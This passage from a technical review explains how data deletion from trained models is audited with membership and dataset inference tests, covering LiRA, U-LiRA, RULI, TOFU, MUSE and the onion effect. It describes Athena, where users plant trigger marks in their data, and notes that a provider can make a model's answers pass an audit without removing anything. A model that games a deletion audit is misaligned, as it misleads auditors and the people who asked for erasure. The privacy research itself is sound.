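Puerto and colleagues got much stronger results when they trained the models further. They trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters for four passes over Wikipedia articles that were not in its earlier training data. The AUC for one paragraph was still only 0.577, but for 500 articles it was 0.997, compared with 0.665 for articles from the same model's pretraining. A hundred articles were enough to raise the AUC above 0.9. For code, where the pretraining result had been no better than guessing, the AUC for 500 documents was now 0.885.

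They also tested Phi-2, a small model they had fine-tuned to answer questions with written-out reasoning. Testing a single question gave an AUC of 0.793, and testing 20 questions together gave 0.993. An auditor checking a small company's fine-tuned model may therefore need only a few dozen records. This may not hold for a model post-trained on millions of examples, given the drop that Zhang and colleagues measured as training data grew.

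A person who asks for deletion may not know exactly which of their texts the developer used. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) designed a set test for this situation, called user inference, in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*. The tester uses some of a person's texts, not necessarily ones in the training set, to check whether the developer fine-tuned the model on anything by that person. This can work because people repeat themselves. For example, a model fine-tuned on some of a person's emails also gets better at predicting their other emails, which share the same signature, contacts and turns of phrase.

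For each of a person's texts, the tester divides the text's probability under the fine-tuned model by its probability under the original model and takes the logarithm. The tester then averages the results. This average is the sum of log-likelihood ratios from the previous section divided by the number of texts, so that people with different numbers of texts can be compared.

Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on three collections, and kept back a tenth of each person's texts for the test. The AUC was 0.88 for 136 senders of Enron emails, 0.66 for 2,839 news sites (each treated as one person), and 0.56 for 5,194 Reddit users. The Enron senders were easiest to detect because each supplied a large share of the training data and because emails contain names and addresses.

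More texts per person helped less than the √k formula predicts. The AUC was 0.62 with one article per news site and 0.68 with 50. If those 50 articles had been independent evidence, the formula would predict about 0.98. The gain was probably smaller because some sites' articles are easier for the fine-tuned model than others', whether or not it has trained on them, and adding articles from the same site does not average out that difference.

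The amount of a person's writing in the training set mattered more. The researchers invented users whose texts all shared a short phrase. The AUC was 0.77 when each user contributed 100 news articles, and close to chance when each contributed five. Removing duplicate articles also lowered the AUC for real news sites, from 0.657 to 0.591.

User inference checks whether a model was trained on any of a person's writing, including texts not named in a deletion request. A developer could remove every email on the person's list and still fail the test because other emails by the same person remain. That failure is useful to know about for someone who wants all their writing removed, but it doesn't show that the developer ignored the request.

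### Image generators

Set tests on image generators concern original training, not fine-tuning, and the results depend heavily on how the generator works. Diffusion models produce a picture by removing noise step by step. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) describes CDI, a set test that Dubiński and colleagues developed for these models. The tester computes a range of scores for each picture, fits a logistic regression (a relative of the linear model above) on some of the suspect and unseen pictures, and compares the two groups on the rest. The tester repeats this with different random splits and averages the p-values. The average can overstate the evidence by up to a factor of two, so a cautious auditor would double it.

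Autoregressive image models turn a picture into tokens and predict them in sequence, as a language model does with text. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 of these models on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with 10,000 training pictures as members and 10,000 unseen ones as non-members. The models learn to generate pictures both with and without labels, so the scores measure how much a picture's label changes the probability the model gives to that picture. This change tends to differ for pictures from the training set.

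The table shows how often their best test recognised a single member at a 1% false-positive rate, and how many suspect pictures the set test needed for a p-value below 0.01.

| Model | Power on one picture | Pictures needed for the set test |
|---|---|---|
| VAR-d30 | 94.6% | 4 |
| RAR-XXL | 49.8% | 8 |
| VAR-d16 | 3.1% | 100 |
| MAR-H | 3.4% | 300 |
| MAR-B | 2.1% | 2,000 |

For VAR-d30, which has 2.1 billion parameters, a set test is hardly necessary because testing single pictures already finds nearly all the members. Set tests help most with models such as VAR-d16, which has 310 million parameters. Testing one picture at a time would miss 97% of its members, but a set test needs only 100 pictures to detect the collection.

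An auditor cannot reliably predict how large a set they need from the test's power on single pictures. The test was slightly better at recognising single training pictures from MAR-H than from VAR-d16, but the set test needed three times as many pictures for MAR-H. At a 1% false-positive rate, power on single pictures depends on the few members with extreme scores, while a set test depends on the average score.

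Testing the diffusion models in the comparison took at least 200 pictures, and the highest power on a single picture was 6.4%. Part of the gap between diffusion and autoregressive models could come from better tests for one kind than for the other, so Kowalczuk and colleagues tried the same plain loss score on both. The score did better than guessing on the autoregressive models but not on the diffusion models, which suggests that the gap comes at least partly from the models themselves. The MAR models, which contain a small diffusion component, were also the hardest autoregressive models to test.

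Changes to the scoring greatly reduced the number of pictures needed. With the procedure from *LLM Dataset Inference*, VAR-d16 needed 2,000 pictures. Replacing the fitted linear model with a sum of the scores, which works when every score tends to be higher for members, cut the number to 600 because no pictures were needed for fitting. Using the scores based on labels reduced it to 100.

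## How set tests are used to check deletion

An auditor checking a deletion knows exactly which records to test, because the deletion request lists them. All of them were members before the deletion, and all should be non-members after it. Sometimes the auditor can also query the model as it was before the deletion, or a model retrained without the forget set. By contrast, an outsider who suspects that a developer trained on a book has to guess which passages to test, and cannot be sure that the developer used any of them.

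### How these advantages enter the test

Having the exact list avoids the dilution that weakens an outsider's test when the developer used only some of the suspect records.

Because the records were all members before the deletion, the auditor can try the test on the original model first. In the earlier example, the forget set had 250 records, with an equal number of comparison records and an AUC of 0.52. The test would detect that set only 20% of the time even if the developer had deleted nothing, so a pass after the deletion would be very weak evidence that the model had forgotten the records. The original model also has known members, which the auditor can use to fit a score.

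Knowing the past status also changes which mistake matters most. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which audits each record separately, points out that researchers tune most membership tests to be right when the result is "member". After a deletion, the auditor needs the test to be right when the result is "non-member". Two tests with the same AUC can differ greatly in how reliable their "non-member" results are. For example, a test that identifies a tenth of members with near certainty and guesses on the rest is useful to an attacker, but an auditor can't use it to confirm that a record is a non-member.

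After deletion, the auditor tests the hypothesis that every record on the list is now a non-member. Because this hypothesis is precise, the false-positive rate is easy to control. The test's power is harder to predict, because a failed deletion may remove the influence of some records but not others.

### Comparing a record with itself

A record's difficulty, which causes most of the variation in scores, is much the same before and after a deletion, so an auditor with both models can subtract it out. Suppose a record's two scores are

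before = h + d + e

after = h + ℓ·d + e′

Here h reflects how predictable the record is, d is the shift that training caused, and e and e′ are random differences specific to each model. The share of the shift that remains is ℓ, which is 0 after a complete deletion and 1 if nothing has changed. Subtracting gives

before − after = (1 − ℓ)·d + (e − e′)

and h disappears. If a single score has a variance of 1 and a record's two scores have a correlation of c, the difference has a variance of 2(1 − c). With c at 0.95, the standard deviation falls from 1 to about 0.32. In the worked example, this raises the separation from 0.071 to about 0.22, and the auditor needs about 120 records instead of 1,200 for 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate. The paired comparison by Banaei and colleagues needed so few documents for the same reason. If c is below 0.5, subtracting adds more noise than it removes.

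A clear difference shows that the deletion changed the scores, but not that it changed them enough. An average drop of 0.05 could mean that the deletion removed all of a 0.05 shift or half of a 0.1 shift. A retrained model helps distinguish these cases, because the unlearned model's score minus the retrained model's score is ℓ·d plus noise, and this difference should average zero after a complete deletion. One retrained model is still an imperfect standard, since retraining with a different random seed would change its scores slightly, and a change shared across the whole forget set does not average out.

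Unlearning can also change a model's behaviour on other data. Gradient ascent, for example, may raise the loss on all text. The auditor can correct for this by subtracting the average change on control records that the deletion should not have affected.

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, designed an audit around this double subtraction. They compare the models' internal activations instead of their answers, because they found that a provider can make a model's answers pass an audit without removing anything from inside it. For each record, they measure four kinds of change between the two models:

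- which internal units respond most strongly;
- how far the record's internal representation has moved;
- whether the record still has the same nearest neighbours;
- how closely it still sits to other examples of its class.

The auditor averages each of the four measures over the forget set and subtracts the average for an equal number of retained records to get a gap. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the labels "forget" and "retain" among the records and recalculates the gaps. The auditor then scales each gap by its usual variation and bases the verdict on the second-largest, so the verdict never rests on one unusual measurement alone.

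The audit gives one verdict for the whole set. Zhou and colleagues report that it was right 98.9% of the time when the request covered a whole class of images and 94.9% when it covered individual images. But a positive verdict means only that the forget set changed more than the controls did. An incomplete deletion could pass, and so could one that made the forget set look stranger than unseen data.

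### Audits without the original model

In *Have you forgotten?*, Liu and Tsaftaris (2020) consider a hospital that leaves a research consortium and wants its scans removed from the shared model. Their auditor has neither the original model nor a retrained one, so it trains two substitutes.

1. The auditor trains a query model on the forget set alone.
2. The auditor trains a calibration model on similar data that contains none of the forget set.
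3. The auditor runs the forget set through the query model, the calibration model and the model under audit, and notes the probability that each gives to the correct label.
4. The auditor compares these probabilities using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This is the largest gap between two cumulative curves, which show what share of the values lies below each point. It is 0 for identical curves and 1 for groups that do not overlap.
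5. The auditor divides the audited model's distance from the query model by the calibration model's distance from the query model.

If the ratio is 1 or more, the audited model resembles the query model no more than the calibration model does, and the auditor concludes that the audited model has forgotten the set. A ratio below 1 means that it has not forgotten the set.

A test of this method used heart scans of 150 patients from two strengths of MRI scanner. The forget set was 7,936 images from the stronger scanner, and the calibration set was 17,408 images from the weaker one.

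| Training data of the audited model | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Forget set only | 0.047 |
| Calibration set and all of the forget set | 0.133 |
| Calibration set and half of the forget set | 0.685 |
| Calibration set and a tenth of the forget set | 0.750 |
| Calibration set only | 1.000 |
| Three quarters of the calibration set | 1.027 |
| Half of the calibration set | 1.146 |

Every verdict was correct, including the one for a model trained on only a tenth of the forget set. But the ratio of exactly 1 is automatic, because that model has the same training data as the calibration model. The method also has no stated false-positive rate, so it is hard to know whether 1.027 is safely above the threshold. And since the two sets came from different scanners, a low ratio might only mean that a model had trained on some images from the stronger scanner.

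In *EMA*, Huang, Li and Li (2021) found that the method could fail badly. They trained a model on 4,000 chest X-rays and audited it on five groups of 800 from the training set. The ratio was above 1 for all five groups, so the method wrongly classified them as forgotten. For 800 X-rays of children that the model had never seen, the ratio was 0.53, which wrongly suggested that the model had trained on them.

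Their alternative, Ensembled Membership Auditing, needs only a calibration model. The auditor trains this model on part of the calibration data and finds the score thresholds that best separate that part from the rest. Each image gets three scores: whether the model predicts the right label, the probability it assigns to that label, and how concentrated its prediction is on a few labels. An image counts as a member if any of the three reaches its threshold. The auditor records a 1 for each member and a 0 for each non-member, and uses a t-test to compare this list with a list of all ones. A p-value of 0.1 or less means the model has forgotten the set.

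This method gave the right answer for all five groups of training images, for the children's X-rays and for 800 unseen images from the original collection. Its answers were still right when the researchers added noise to up to 40% of the calibration images.

The final step is still a poor fit for deletion. The test starts from the assumption that the model remembers every image. By the t-test formula, three zeros are enough to bring the p-value below 0.1, whether the set has 800 images or 8,000. An image with a correct prediction always counts as a member, so the results on the X-rays may depend largely on the model classifying its training images almost perfectly. If a deletion caused the model to misclassify just three images with low confidence, the whole set could pass as forgotten. Like the 2020 method, this audit gives a verdict on the set, but it tests whether the model still remembers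 all of the records, when the question for erasure is whether it remembers any of them.

### Scores that use a retrained model

Researchers who develop unlearning methods often work with small fine-tuning sets, so retraining a model for comparison is practical. Two widely used benchmarks rely on such retraining. The first, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), contains 20 generated questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Since these authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from fine-tuning. The forget sets cover 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions).

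For each question, the tester calculates a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers ÷ probability of a paraphrased right answer

Each probability is adjusted for the answer's length. A low ratio means the model favours the right answer. The paraphrase helps catch a model that has lost the exact wording but kept the fact.

The tester calculates the ratios for the whole forget set with both the unlearned model and a model fine-tuned on the retain set alone. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two lists of ratios. Its p-value is the "forget quality", and a value near 1 means the test found little difference. Maini and colleagues preferred this to a paired t-test because two lists can have the same average but very different distributions. However, the test ignores which question each ratio came from, so it doesn't remove differences in difficulty between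 questions as a paired test would.

Before any unlearning, the p-value for the 400-question set was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. None of the four unlearning methods reached a p-value of 0.05 on the smallest forget set. Some methods scored well on larger forget sets, but the models they produced were unusable.

Forget quality tests the set as a whole, but its values are hard to compare across sets of different sizes. If the largest gap between the two curves is 0.1, the p-value is about 0.99 for 40 questions and about 0.04 for 400. The models differ by the same amount in both cases, but 40 questions are too few to detect the difference. *TULIP* (2026) has the same problem because it uses this measure on a forget set of 20 questions about a sales contract, where the largest gap would have to be about 0.45 to give a p-value below 0.05.

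*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that forget quality changes substantially depending on whether the tester uses the original answers or paraphrases of them. A method can therefore look successful with one wording but not the other.

The second benchmark, by Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, uses news articles and the Harry Potter books. Its privacy-leakage score is based on the AUC between the forget set and unseen texts from the same source:

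leakage = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) ÷ AUC of the retrained model

This AUC is reversed from the one used so far. It is near 0 when forgotten texts look more familiar than unseen ones, and near 1 when they look less familiar. A negative leakage score therefore means the model has forgotten too little, and a positive score means it has forgotten too much. The researchers multiply the leakage score by 100 and treat results between −5 and 5 as acceptable.

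Dividing by the retrained model's result helps when the forget set and the unseen texts differ for reasons unrelated to training. On the news articles, for example, the retrained model had an AUC of 0.47 instead of 0.5. Gulati and Wunder go further and require the comparison to work on the retrained model before an auditor can use it.

The table shows some of the results on news articles. The last column measures how well the model still answers questions about the retain set.

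| Model | Leakage | Score on retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set | −96.1 | 44.8 |

Plain gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model on leakage, but only by ruining the model: it predicted all text equally badly, so the forget set did not stand out. Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set raised the loss on the forget set so far that its texts stood out as unusually unfamiliar.

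Newer methods do much better on this measure. *GROM* (2026) reports leakage of −3.80 on the news articles and −0.22 on the books. Such small values should be read cautiously, because *EvoMU* (2026) warns that results from the underlying membership test can vary widely with the choice of texts. With 100 forgotten and 100 unseen texts, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, or about nine points of leakage. Testing the retrained model on the same texts cancels some of that error, but a result from so few texts could still fall inside or outside the five-point limit by chance.

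The leakage score is an average over pairs of records, so it can be zero even when some records look too familiar, if others look unfamiliar enough to balance them.

### Marks that users plant in advance

Ordinary records leave faint traces in a model, but users can plant stronger ones before they hand over their data. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) presents one such method, Athena. A user chooses a secret mark, such as four pixels set to a fixed value, and a random target label. The user then adds the mark to some of their images and changes those images' labels to the target. A model trained on this data learns to give the target label to any image with the mark.

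After requesting deletion, the user submits new images with the mark and counts how many receive the target label. On handwritten digits, about 96% of marked images received it if the company had kept the data, and 11% if it had not. The user can estimate the first rate by querying the model before the deletion, and the second by trying a mark the model was not trained on.

Suppose the two rates are 80% and 10%. With five queries, a user who accuses the company after three or more hits has a false-positive rate of about 0.9% and misses a failure to delete about 5.8% of the time. With ten queries and a threshold of four hits, the false-positive rate is about 1.3%, and the chance of a miss falls below 0.1%.

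In the experiments, 5% of users took part and marked half of their images. Thirty queries brought both error rates below 0.1% on average, on four image datasets and one of news text. When users marked more records, the model learned the mark more reliably, which widened the gap between the mark's success rates for deleted and undeleted data. Sommer and colleagues estimate that a user needs at least a few tens of records. They also simulated a company that tried to remove the marks without deleting the data. On handwritten digits, this cut the mark's success rate for undeleted data from 96% to 67%, but a test with 30 queries still missed undeleted data only about five times in 100,000.

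Individual users' results varied around these averages. A few users whose data the company had deleted still got many hits, probably because someone else had planted a similar mark. More queries do not help such a user, because they all test the same mark. Combining results from several users does help. On CIFAR10, the chance of missing a company that had kept the data was 3.8% with one user, 0.1% with two and less than 0.001% with three.

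Athena checks whether one user's data was deleted, or several users' data when they combine results. It can't help people whose data the developer has already collected without a mark. It works best for checking whether a company retrained its model, because an approximate deletion method might remove a strong, artificial pattern but leave fainter traces of the user's ordinary images, or the other way round.

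### Estimating how much the model has forgotten

A verdict of "forgotten" or "not forgotten" gives little information about a partial deletion. In *SMI*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose Statistical Membership Inference, which estimates what share of the forget set looks like non-members. It needs access to the model's internal features but no extra training.

The auditor collects these features for the forget set, for known members and for known non-members. The method treats the forget set as a mixture in which a share w behaves like non-members and the rest like members. For a single feature, the variance of the mixture would be

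w × (non-members' variance) + (1 − w) × (members' variance) + w(1 − w) × (gap between their averages)²

The last term appears because mixing two groups with different averages spreads the values out. The auditor chooses the w that best matches the forget set across all the features and the correlations between them. A second version, which compares the groups more flexibly, was more accurate.

Sun and colleagues used the second version to compare full retraining with three approximate methods on eight combinations of image collection, model and forget-set size.

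| Method | Estimated share that looks like non-members |
|---|---|
| Full retraining | 90–94% |
| Further training on the retain set | 55–69% |
| Fisher (adds noise to the parameters) | 33–45% |
| SCRUB (alternates forgetting and retraining steps) | 62–78% |

Full retraining should score 100%, so the estimates are more useful for ranking methods than as literal percentages. In a test on one dataset with ten classes, the estimates stabilized at about 200 images, or 20 per class.

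The result is an average over the set. A score of 70% could mean that the model has completely forgotten seven in ten images, or that it has partly forgotten all of them. The method assumes the first. It also can't detect too much forgetting, because w cannot exceed 1, even though Sun and colleagues themselves argue that unlearning can leave records looking unlike both members and non-members.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, also avoid retraining but return to judging the set as a whole. They argue that unlearning weakens the signal in each record so much that testing records one at a time makes little sense. Their auditor splits the forget set in half and measures the statistical dependence between the two halves' internal features, which should be higher for members. The auditor then checks whether the result is closer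 to that of known members or known non-members. The verdicts were usually more accurate with 2,000 images per set than with 400. It is less clear that the method works for the reason they give, because they pair images from the two halves at random, so the measure may partly reflect how widely the features are spread.

### Turning successful guesses into a bound on ε

Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical guarantee, expressed by a number ε (epsilon). In its simplest form, the guarantee is that for any outcome an observer might see,

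probability with the unlearned model ≤ e^ε × probability with a model that never used the forget set

and the same with the two models swapped. If ε is 0, no test can tell the models apart. If ε is 1, the probability of any outcome can differ by a factor of up to about 2.7. The guarantee covers the worst case, because it applies to every possible test and every possible forget set.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test such guarantees by trying to break them.

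1. The auditor divides a pool of candidate data into batches and randomly picks half of them.
2. The auditor trains a model on the retain set and the chosen batches, then uses the unlearning method to remove those batches.
3. Using only the unlearned model's outputs, the auditor guesses which batches the model trained on and then unlearned, and which it never saw. The auditor may skip uncertain batches.
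4. The auditor repeats this many times and calculates how large ε must be to allow so many correct guesses.

In the simplest case, a model trains on one of two batches and then unlearns it, and the auditor guesses which batch it was. The probability of any output can differ by a factor of up to e^ε between the unlearned model and a model that trained on neither batch, so it can differ by up to e^(2ε) between the two possible unlearned models. This limits the auditor's chance of guessing correctly to at most e^(2ε)/(1 + e^(2ε)). If the auditor is right 90% of the time, ε must be at least ln(9)/2, or about 1.1. This figure doesn't account for chance in a limited number of runs.

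The lower bound on ε differed sharply between methods. It was about 0 for model clipping, a certified method that adds noise during unlearning. On CIFAR-100, it was about 82 for further training on the retain set and about 80 for gradient ascent followed by such training. The highest bound, 142.5, was for a method that comes with a proof, but the proof assumes a convex loss, where any local minimum is also a global minimum, and neural networks do not meet this condition.

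The auditor made guesses about 3,000 single images in each run, and being right roughly 70% of the time would be enough for a bound of 142.5. A bound this large does not mean that the auditor could identify each image with near certainty, because it applies to the forget set as a whole and many weak signals add up, as in other set tests. This also makes bounds from different experiments hard to compare. On text from Shakespeare's plays, where the auditor made only 100 guesses, the same gradient ascent method had a bound of 0.17.

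The test's design also explains part of the gap between certified and uncertified methods. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested the certified methods with six large batches, because these methods limit each image's influence so strongly that testing images one at a time would reveal little. With six batches and 100 runs, their formula cannot give a bound above about 3.2, even if every guess is right. Comparing a result near 0 with 142.5 therefore exaggerates the difference, though the result is still good evidence that this auditor could barely beat chance.

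The bound can disprove a guarantee but not confirm one, since a better auditor might guess more accurately. On simple convex problems, where the theory is more exact, auditing one method certified at an ε of 10 gave a lower bound of only about 2.5. The audit also requires training many models and running unlearning on them, so it tests the unlearning method in general and cannot show whether a company carried out a particular deletion request.

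## The case for testing each record

The right to erasure belongs to each person, so on this view a deletion is complete only when it has worked for everyone it covers. An average over the forget set is not a fair summary, because models memorise a few records far more strongly than the rest.

### How an average hides a few records

Suppose a forget set has 1,000 records and the deletion worked for 990 of them. The other ten still have a separation of 5, meaning their scores average five standard deviations above those of non-members. They raise the set's average score by only 0.05 standard deviations. Multiplying by √1,000 gives an expected test statistic of 1.58, slightly below the threshold of 1.645 for a 5% false-positive rate, so a test of the mean has a power of about 47%. If only one such record remains, the power falls to about 7%, compared with 5% for flagging sets at random.

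Testing each record works much better here. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 3.09, and each of the ten records has about a 97% chance of exceeding it. The auditor should expect about one false alarm among the other 990. The developer gets a list of about 11 records, nearly all of them correctly flagged. But the auditor can't fail every deletion that produces a flag, because with 1,000 tests even a perfect deletion would produce at least one flag 63% of the time.

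*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar argument about how researchers judge membership tests. It compares two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy.

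They also found a real test whose average was misleading. On CIFAR-10, a test that used only the loss was right about 60% of the time. But of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the test most confidently labelled as members, only 48% were members. An image can have a low loss just because it is easy to classify.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The likelihood-ratio attack from the earlier experiments on web text, usually called LiRA, avoids this mistake. On image classifiers it works in five steps.

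1. The tester trains many reference models (often called shadow models), each on a random half of the available data. About half of them will have trained on any given record.
2. The tester shows the record to every reference model and notes the probability p that each gives to the correct label.
3. The tester converts each p to log(p/(1 − p)). Probabilities bunch up near 1, and this scale spreads them into something close to a bell curve.
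4. The tester fits one bell curve to the values from models that trained on the record, and another to the values from models that did not.
5. The tester gets the same value from the model under test and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second. A high ratio suggests a member.

For example, suppose a record's curves are centred on 6 for members and 2 for non-members, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the model under test gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%, the value is about 5, which is roughly 55 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. For an easier record with curves centred on 5.2 and 5.0, the same 99.3% is almost no evidence either way.

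With 256 reference models, LiRA had a power of 8.4% on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The loss alone had a power of zero, and the best earlier attack reached 2.2%. LiRA's power was 27.6% on CIFAR-100 and 1.4% on a small language model. Different versions of the conversion in step 3 all gave an AUC between 0.68 and 0.72, but their power at low false-positive rates differed by orders of magnitude. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still ranks LiRA as the state of the art when the tester can train enough reference models.

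At a power of 8.4%, LiRA still misses more than nine in ten members, so an auditor can't conclude from a negative result that a record wasn't in the training data.

Unusual records tend to be the most exposed. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 images from outside CIFAR-10 to the training set and found them easier to detect than ordinary ones. Deliberately mislabeled images were even easier to detect, since a model is unlikely to predict a wrong label confidently unless it has trained on the image with that label.

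### Applying the attack after a deletion

LiRA compares records the model trained on with records it never trained on. After an approximate deletion, neither group quite matches a deleted record, which the model trained on and then partly forgot. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) therefore changed one of LiRA's two groups of reference models. In their version, U-LiRA, the models in that group train on the record and then unlearn it, while the other models never train on it.

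They trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran each unlearning method on 40 different forget sets per classifier, producing 10,240 unlearned models. Each forget set had 200 images from a single class. Half of the unlearned models served as reference models, with 128 for each image and status, and the other half were tested. For comparison, they also ran a common test that needs less compute and applies the same rule to every image.

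Before any unlearning, both tests were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two best methods, the test that needs less compute fell below 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. U-LiRA's accuracy was still two to three times as far above 50% as the other test's. The two tests ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so a test that needs less compute may be enough to choose between methods but not to decide whether any of them is good enough.

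The effect of unlearning also varied widely between individual images. Every method made some deleted images easier to identify. One method, gradient ascent with training on the retain set, also made nearly 70% of the retained images easier to identify, probably because the extra training fitted the model more closely to them.

Hayes and colleagues then fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 invented ones that it memorised. The invented examples included private facts about fictional people, false answers and random strings. As the model unlearned the private facts and false answers, U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80%. Its accuracy on the random strings was lowest after two passes of unlearning. It then rose because the model now assigned the strings unusually low probabilities, and by the tenth pass it was as high as before unlearning. The researchers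 tried to prevent this by no longer unlearning a string once its loss was high enough. But the string's loss often kept rising as the model unlearned the others, and U-LiRA's accuracy was still above 75%.

As with the language models tested earlier, the order of the training data could change how a record was classified. U-LiRA wrongly classified one image as a non-member for ten of 100 models that had all unlearned it. The main results are also average accuracies, which Carlini and colleagues warn against, so they don't show how many people a tester could identify with confidence.

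### Privacy leakage and closeness to retraining

U-LiRA compares an unlearned model with retrained ones, but unlearning can change how a model responds even to records it never saw. A difference from the retrained models may therefore come from the unlearning process and not from earlier training on the record. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces RULI, a test designed to measure the two effects separately.

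- To measure privacy leakage, the tester checks whether the unlearned model's output on a record looks more like that of models that trained on it and unlearned it, or of models that never saw it but unlearned other records.
- To measure efficacy, meaning closeness to retraining, the tester checks whether an output on the record came from an unlearned model or from one trained without it.

RULI also changes which records the tester examines. Most evaluations pick deleted records at random, and the model never strongly memorised most of those. Naderloui and colleagues used LiRA to find 600 strongly memorised images, then mixed them with 600 that were hard to detect. They suspect unlearning is harder on a mixed set because each update averages over many images and may be too weak for the memorised ones.

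The table shows the power to detect privacy leakage at a 1% false-positive rate on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs. The methods are SCRUB, described earlier, and a sparse method that deletes the model's smallest parameters and then trains it further on the retain set.

| Unlearning method | Images tested | U-LiRA | RULI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | Random, from one class | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| SCRUB | Strongly memorised | 8.6% | 11.8% |
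| Sparse | Random, from one class | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Sparse | Strongly memorised | 1.6% | 1.4% |

For SCRUB, the choice of images mattered much more than the choice of test. An auditor who looked only at random images would have concluded that SCRUB leaked almost nothing.

The sparse method leaked very little even about memorised images, but its results were further from retraining than SCRUB's. RULI distinguished it from retraining with a power of 23.3%, compared with 8.8% for SCRUB. After the sparse method was applied, the model correctly classified only 45% of the other memorised images it was supposed to keep, compared with 96% for a retrained model. Someone who wants to keep their membership secret might accept the sparse method, but it fails the usual standard of matching a retrained model.

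RULI can also find leakage in text. Its power reached 54% at a 1% false-positive rate on small language models that had unlearned memorised seven-token sequences. Sun and colleagues separately compared audits on images and found that, among those based on membership attacks, RULI and LiRA did best in most settings.

### Measuring how completely each record is forgotten

A yes-or-no verdict poorly describes a record that the model has half forgotten. Wang and colleagues instead give every record a membership score between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means the model still fits the record as closely as it did after training, and a score of 0 means its response to the record comes entirely from general patterns. Unlearning completeness is 1 minus this score.

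To compute the membership score, the auditor needs the original model and at least one model that never trained on the record. The auditor fills in a series of steps between the two models' responses, each representing a different degree of fit. At each step, the auditor fits a distribution of likely responses and calculates what share of it lies below the audited model's response. The score is a weighted average of these shares.

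In a test on CIFAR-100 with batches of 500 deleted images, this method outperformed LiRA and several other attacks when each could use only one reference model. This comparison favors the new method because LiRA needs many models to estimate its curves, but the result is still relevant to an auditor who has only one reference model.

The score can't detect excessive forgetting. If a record is far less familiar to the model than unseen data, almost none of any distribution lies below the model's response to it, so the score is close to 0. The auditor would then report complete forgetting for records like the random strings in PaLM 2, which stood out because the model had forgotten them excessively.

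### Removing exposed records can expose others

Even a perfect deletion can change the risk for people who did not ask for one. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) used LiRA to find the 5,000 most exposed of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, removed them and trained new models on the rest. Before the removal, LiRA's power at a false-positive rate of 0.01% was 1.5% on the full set and 0.1% on the 45,000 images that were kept. After the retraining, its power on those 45,000 images rose to 0.6%.

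The researchers call this the onion effect, because removing one layer of exposed records uncovers another. They ruled out several explanations. Removing 5,000 random images had almost no effect on LiRA's power, so the smaller training set did not explain the effect. They also tested whether the model had used freed capacity to memorise other images, but the effect remained when they added 5,000 mislabelled images from CIFAR-100 to use up that capacity.

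The most likely explanation is that an image becomes unusual when similar but more unusual images are removed. In one case, removing ten carefully chosen images raised LiRA's accuracy on another image from 66% to 81%. Someone could exploit this by requesting the deletion of records chosen to expose a particular person.

The onion effect gives auditors a reason to test retained records as well as deleted ones, and to repeat the tests after each new deletion. It also makes a pass on a single record weaker evidence that the model has forgotten it, because a test may miss a record while similar records mask it, then detect it after other people's records are deleted. Gu, He and Chen (2025), in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, found that approximate unlearning sometimes increased the risk to retained records even in models trained with differential privacy,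 a technique that limits how much any one record can affect a model.

### Set tests for a few strong signals

Supporters of set tests can reply that these tests don't have to use the mean. An auditor could test only the largest score in the set, with a threshold strict enough to allow for 1,000 chances of a false alarm. Dividing a 5% false alarm rate by 1,000 gives 0.005% per record, or a threshold of 3.89. A single record with a separation of 5 exceeds that threshold about 87% of the time, so this test usually finds a record that a test of the mean almost always misses.

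Testing the largest score works poorly when each of many records carries only a weak signal. If all 1,000 records have a separation of 0.071, as in the earlier worked example, this test has a power of only about 6%, compared with 73% for a test of the mean. An auditor rarely knows in advance whether a failed deletion will leave a weak signal in many records or a strong one in a few.

Higher criticism is a test for the cases in between, where a small share of records carry a signal. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, took the idea from a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce about 12.5. Tukey suggested measuring how far the number of significant results exceeds what chance would produce,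 in standard deviations. For k records and a significance level α, this is

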